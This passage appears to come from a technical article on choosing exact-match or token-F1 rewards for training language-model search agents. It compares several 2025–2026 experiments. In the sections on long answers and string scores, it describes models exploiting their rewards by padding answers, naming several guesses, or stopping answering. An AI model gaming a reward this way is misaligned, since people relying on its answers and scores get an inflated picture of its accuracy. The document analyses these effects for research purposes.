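Adding "1960" makes the gold list complete in this example. With EM, "1960" then has an advantage of 2 and the other four attempts have −0.5 each, the same as with a perfect judge. With F1, the advantage of "1960" rises to 1.6, but the wrong date still has 0.8, so training still makes a wrong answer more likely.

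When an attempt does match an incomplete list, EM penalizes correct answers that the list omits. Suppose the list again has only the full date, and the last attempt is "July 4, 1960" instead of "1912". That attempt gets an advantage of 2 and the other four get −0.5, so training discourages the correct "1960" as much as the wrong answers. With F1, "1960" gets an advantage of 0.2, but the wrong answer "July 4, 1961" gets 0.6.

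So training with EM wastes some correct attempts and discourages others, while training with F1 encourages some wrong ones. Experiments have given conflicting results on which fault matters more.

### Long answers and lists of guesses

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem with EM as a reward for search agents trained with a language model in place of the search engine. In preliminary experiments, agents rewarded with EM often wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to F1 and used it for every agent they trained, including their version of Search-R1.

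This observation is hard to reconcile with EM as defined here. A long answer that contains the gold answer has an EM of 0, so a model gains nothing by padding. It does gain under containment match, which doesn't penalize extra text. Sun and colleagues define EM strictly for their evaluation, but they don't say how the reward matched answers in their preliminary experiments. The observation is good evidence against containment match as a reward and weak evidence against strict EM.

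F1 makes long lists of guesses unprofitable, but not short ones. Suppose the gold answer is one word, and the model gives its best candidate a probability p₁ of being right and its second-best a probability p₂. Answering with the first alone has an expected F1 of p₁. Naming both gives an F1 of 2/3 if either is right, so the expected F1 is

(2/3) × (p₁ + p₂)

Under F1, naming both candidates has a higher expected reward than naming only the likelier one whenever p₂ is more than half of p₁. With probabilities of 40% and 30%, for example, naming both raises the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.47. Strict EM gives 0 for naming both, so the model gets a higher expected reward by naming only the likelier one.

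### Two experiments with opposite results

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt the Search-R1 set-up and changed the reward. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four facts. Both groups tested their agents on the same seven question sets. The averages, multiplied by 100, were:

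| Model | Reward | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (Xu and colleagues) | EM | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| | F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| | F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| 3B (Xu and colleagues) | EM | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| | F1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| | F1 with penalties | 32.1 | 40.0 |
| 0.8B (Jayadas and colleagues) | EM | 27.1 | 34.0 |
| | F1 | 30.5 | 39.3 |
| | F1 with a floor | 30.7 | 38.9 |

The 7B model trained on EM beat the one trained on plain F1, even when F1 was the test score. Xu and colleagues trace this to a collapse during F1 training, in which the model gave a final answer less and less often, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched. These penalties stopped the collapse and put F1 ahead of EM at both sizes.

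The size of the gap between plain F1 and EM is less certain than its direction. Over a third of the 3.1-point difference in EM at 7B comes from Bamboogle, where the models differ by about ten answers out of only 125. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the F1-trained model was ahead by 3 points. At 3B, the two rewards were nearly level. The published tables give one result per set-up, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

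Jayadas and colleagues repeated each training run, using three random seeds per reward. Their third reward, F1 with a floor, gives 0.1 to an answer in the correct format that shares no word with the gold answer. After at most 180 training steps, the EM-trained model scored lowest at every seed. It also scored lowest on containment match, which none of the three rewards used. All nine runs scored far above the untrained model's EM of 9.2, so EM worked as a reward, but less well than the other two.

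With only three seeds, however, EM could have come last by chance. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last at all three seeds with a probability of 1/27, or about 4%. The probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 3/27, or about 11%. Jayadas and colleagues had chosen EM beforehand as the reward to test, but they hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose.

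Jayadas and colleagues also saved each model every ten steps, tested every saved version, and reported the best score on those same test questions. This favors lucky results and can inflate some runs more than others. Models trained with plain F1 as the reward beat those trained with EM by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, and Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap clearly larger than this effect.

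Even that gap may partly reflect a slow start. That seed ran longest, and by step 310 its EM-trained model had risen from 24.9 to 31.8, compared with 30.9 for the model trained on floored F1 and 35.2 for the one trained on plain F1. Several runs were still improving when the computing budget ran out.

The R1-Searcher project of 2025 made an earlier comparison at 7 billion parameters. According to Jayadas and colleagues, it found F1 better than EM, but with a single seed. If that result holds, model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues found the opposite at the same size.

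### What could explain the disagreement

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that EM fails on small models because exact matches are too rare. If a model matches the gold answer with probability p on each attempt, a group of five contains no match with probability

(1 − p)⁵

Early in training, about 4.5% of attempts by Jayadas and colleagues' model matched exactly. At that rate, 79% of the groups would contain no match and so provide no signal under EM. The true share was probably higher, because questions differ in difficulty and the matches would cluster on the easy ones. The researchers didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, so they couldn't test the explanation directly. But training on EM did change the model in smaller steps than training on F1, as you would expect from a weaker signal.

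Stronger models have this problem less often. Liu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model with an average EM of about 14% before training and a 30-billion-parameter model with about 36%. At those rates, 47% of the smaller model's groups and 11% of the larger model's would have no match. Training with EM rewards, plus a small term for format, raised average EM to 37% for the smaller model and 46% for the larger one.

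Larger groups help too. If each attempt has a 4.5% chance of matching, increasing the group from five attempts to 16 cuts the share of groups without a match from 79% to 48%. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that this might be a better remedy than changing the reward. F1 also can't always separate attempts that EM scores the same. About a third of the questions in Liu and colleagues' audit have a single-token gold answer, and an attempt at one of these gets an F1 above 0 only if it contains that token.

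The training algorithms also differed. Xu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares an attempt's reward with a learned prediction of that reward instead of with the rewards of other attempts. The model can therefore still learn from a question when all five attempts score zero. This may help explain why EM did comparatively well in their experiment, as may the larger models and easier training questions, but it doesn't explain why F1 did badly.

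Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing answer getting the same reward of 0 as a wrong one, so the model drifts towards not answering, which is easier. But EM also gives both a 0. If anything, F1 should make answering more attractive, since it gives some wrong answers partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues trained on plain F1 without any penalty and saw no such collapse, and they consider its trigger an open question.

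The experiment went wrong in a similar way with the EM reward. On the four question sets that need several facts, the EM-trained model failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Unfinished attempts count as wrong. All three models were most accurate when they finished after two searches, and among those attempts the EM-trained model was right most often, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. This comparison is a little unfair because each model finished different questions.

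So in both experiments, the lower-scoring model fell behind mainly because it gave fewer answers. Worse answers explained less of the gap, if any of it. Much of the apparent difference between EM and F1 as rewards may come from whether training teaches the model to finish with an answer.

Xu and colleagues added the penalties only to F1, so F1's lead over EM in their results may come from the penalties rather than from partial credit. Testing an EM reward with the same penalties would separate the two effects. The reward floor that Jayadas and colleagues used works similarly, because it gives a wrong answer in the correct format at least 0.1 more than no answer. It made their model finish more often but barely changed its average accuracy. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* also describes adding a small bonus for wrong answers to a reward from a model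 judge, which made almost no difference. Such terms seem to help a good deal when a model has stopped answering, but very little otherwise.

### String scores at both ends

Xu et al. and Jayadas et al. both tested their agents by string matching, mostly against short gold lists like those used in training. A reward that changes how a model words its answers can therefore change its test score without changing how often the model is right.

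*SanSi* (2026) describes an answer generator trained with a reward that often treated an answer with one added word as equal to the shorter version. With one variant of this reward, the average answer grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words. EM fell by 22.9 points to 9.6, and F1 fell by 10.4 points to 29.1, but the share of answers graded correct was 37.0% before training and 37.5% after. With another variant, 17.5% of the answers contained the gold answer plus extra words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for the film "Dr. Socrates". The grader accepted 95.6% of these, and very few were lists of guesses.

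The gaps between EM and F1 rewards are much smaller than this, so modest changes in wording could account for some of them. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the F1-trained model's answers were about 18% longer than the EM-trained model's during the first 250 steps, before the collapse. The extra length would lower the F1-trained model's EM even if both models were right equally often. Answer length is a weaker explanation for the results at 0.8B, because the EM-trained model was last both on EM, which penalizes longer answers, and on containment match, which doesn't. Neither experiment had people or a model judge check the answers, so it is unclear how much the rewards changed actual correctness.

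The rewards recorded during training can't replace such a check, because one curve may be higher than another simply because its reward is more generous. At the first measurement, the three kinds of model that Jayadas and colleagues trained all produced exact matches in 4.5 to 4.8% of attempts, but their average rewards were already 0.045 for EM, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the floor.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* compares two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B agents: F1 and verdicts from a cheap model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the trained agents on questions from ten datasets. Averaged over three runs, the agents trained on Flash-Lite's verdicts did clearly better than those trained on F1.

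The two judges agreed on 97.6% of answers, which raises the worry that the agents had learned to produce answers that Gemini in particular would accept. This is less likely because replacing the training judge with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano gave about the same result, and a manual check of 100 of the stronger judge's verdicts found strong agreement. The questions all had short answers and few valid alternatives, so a cheap judge could handle them. No agent in the comparison was trained with EM as the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how well such an agent would have done when scored by a judge.
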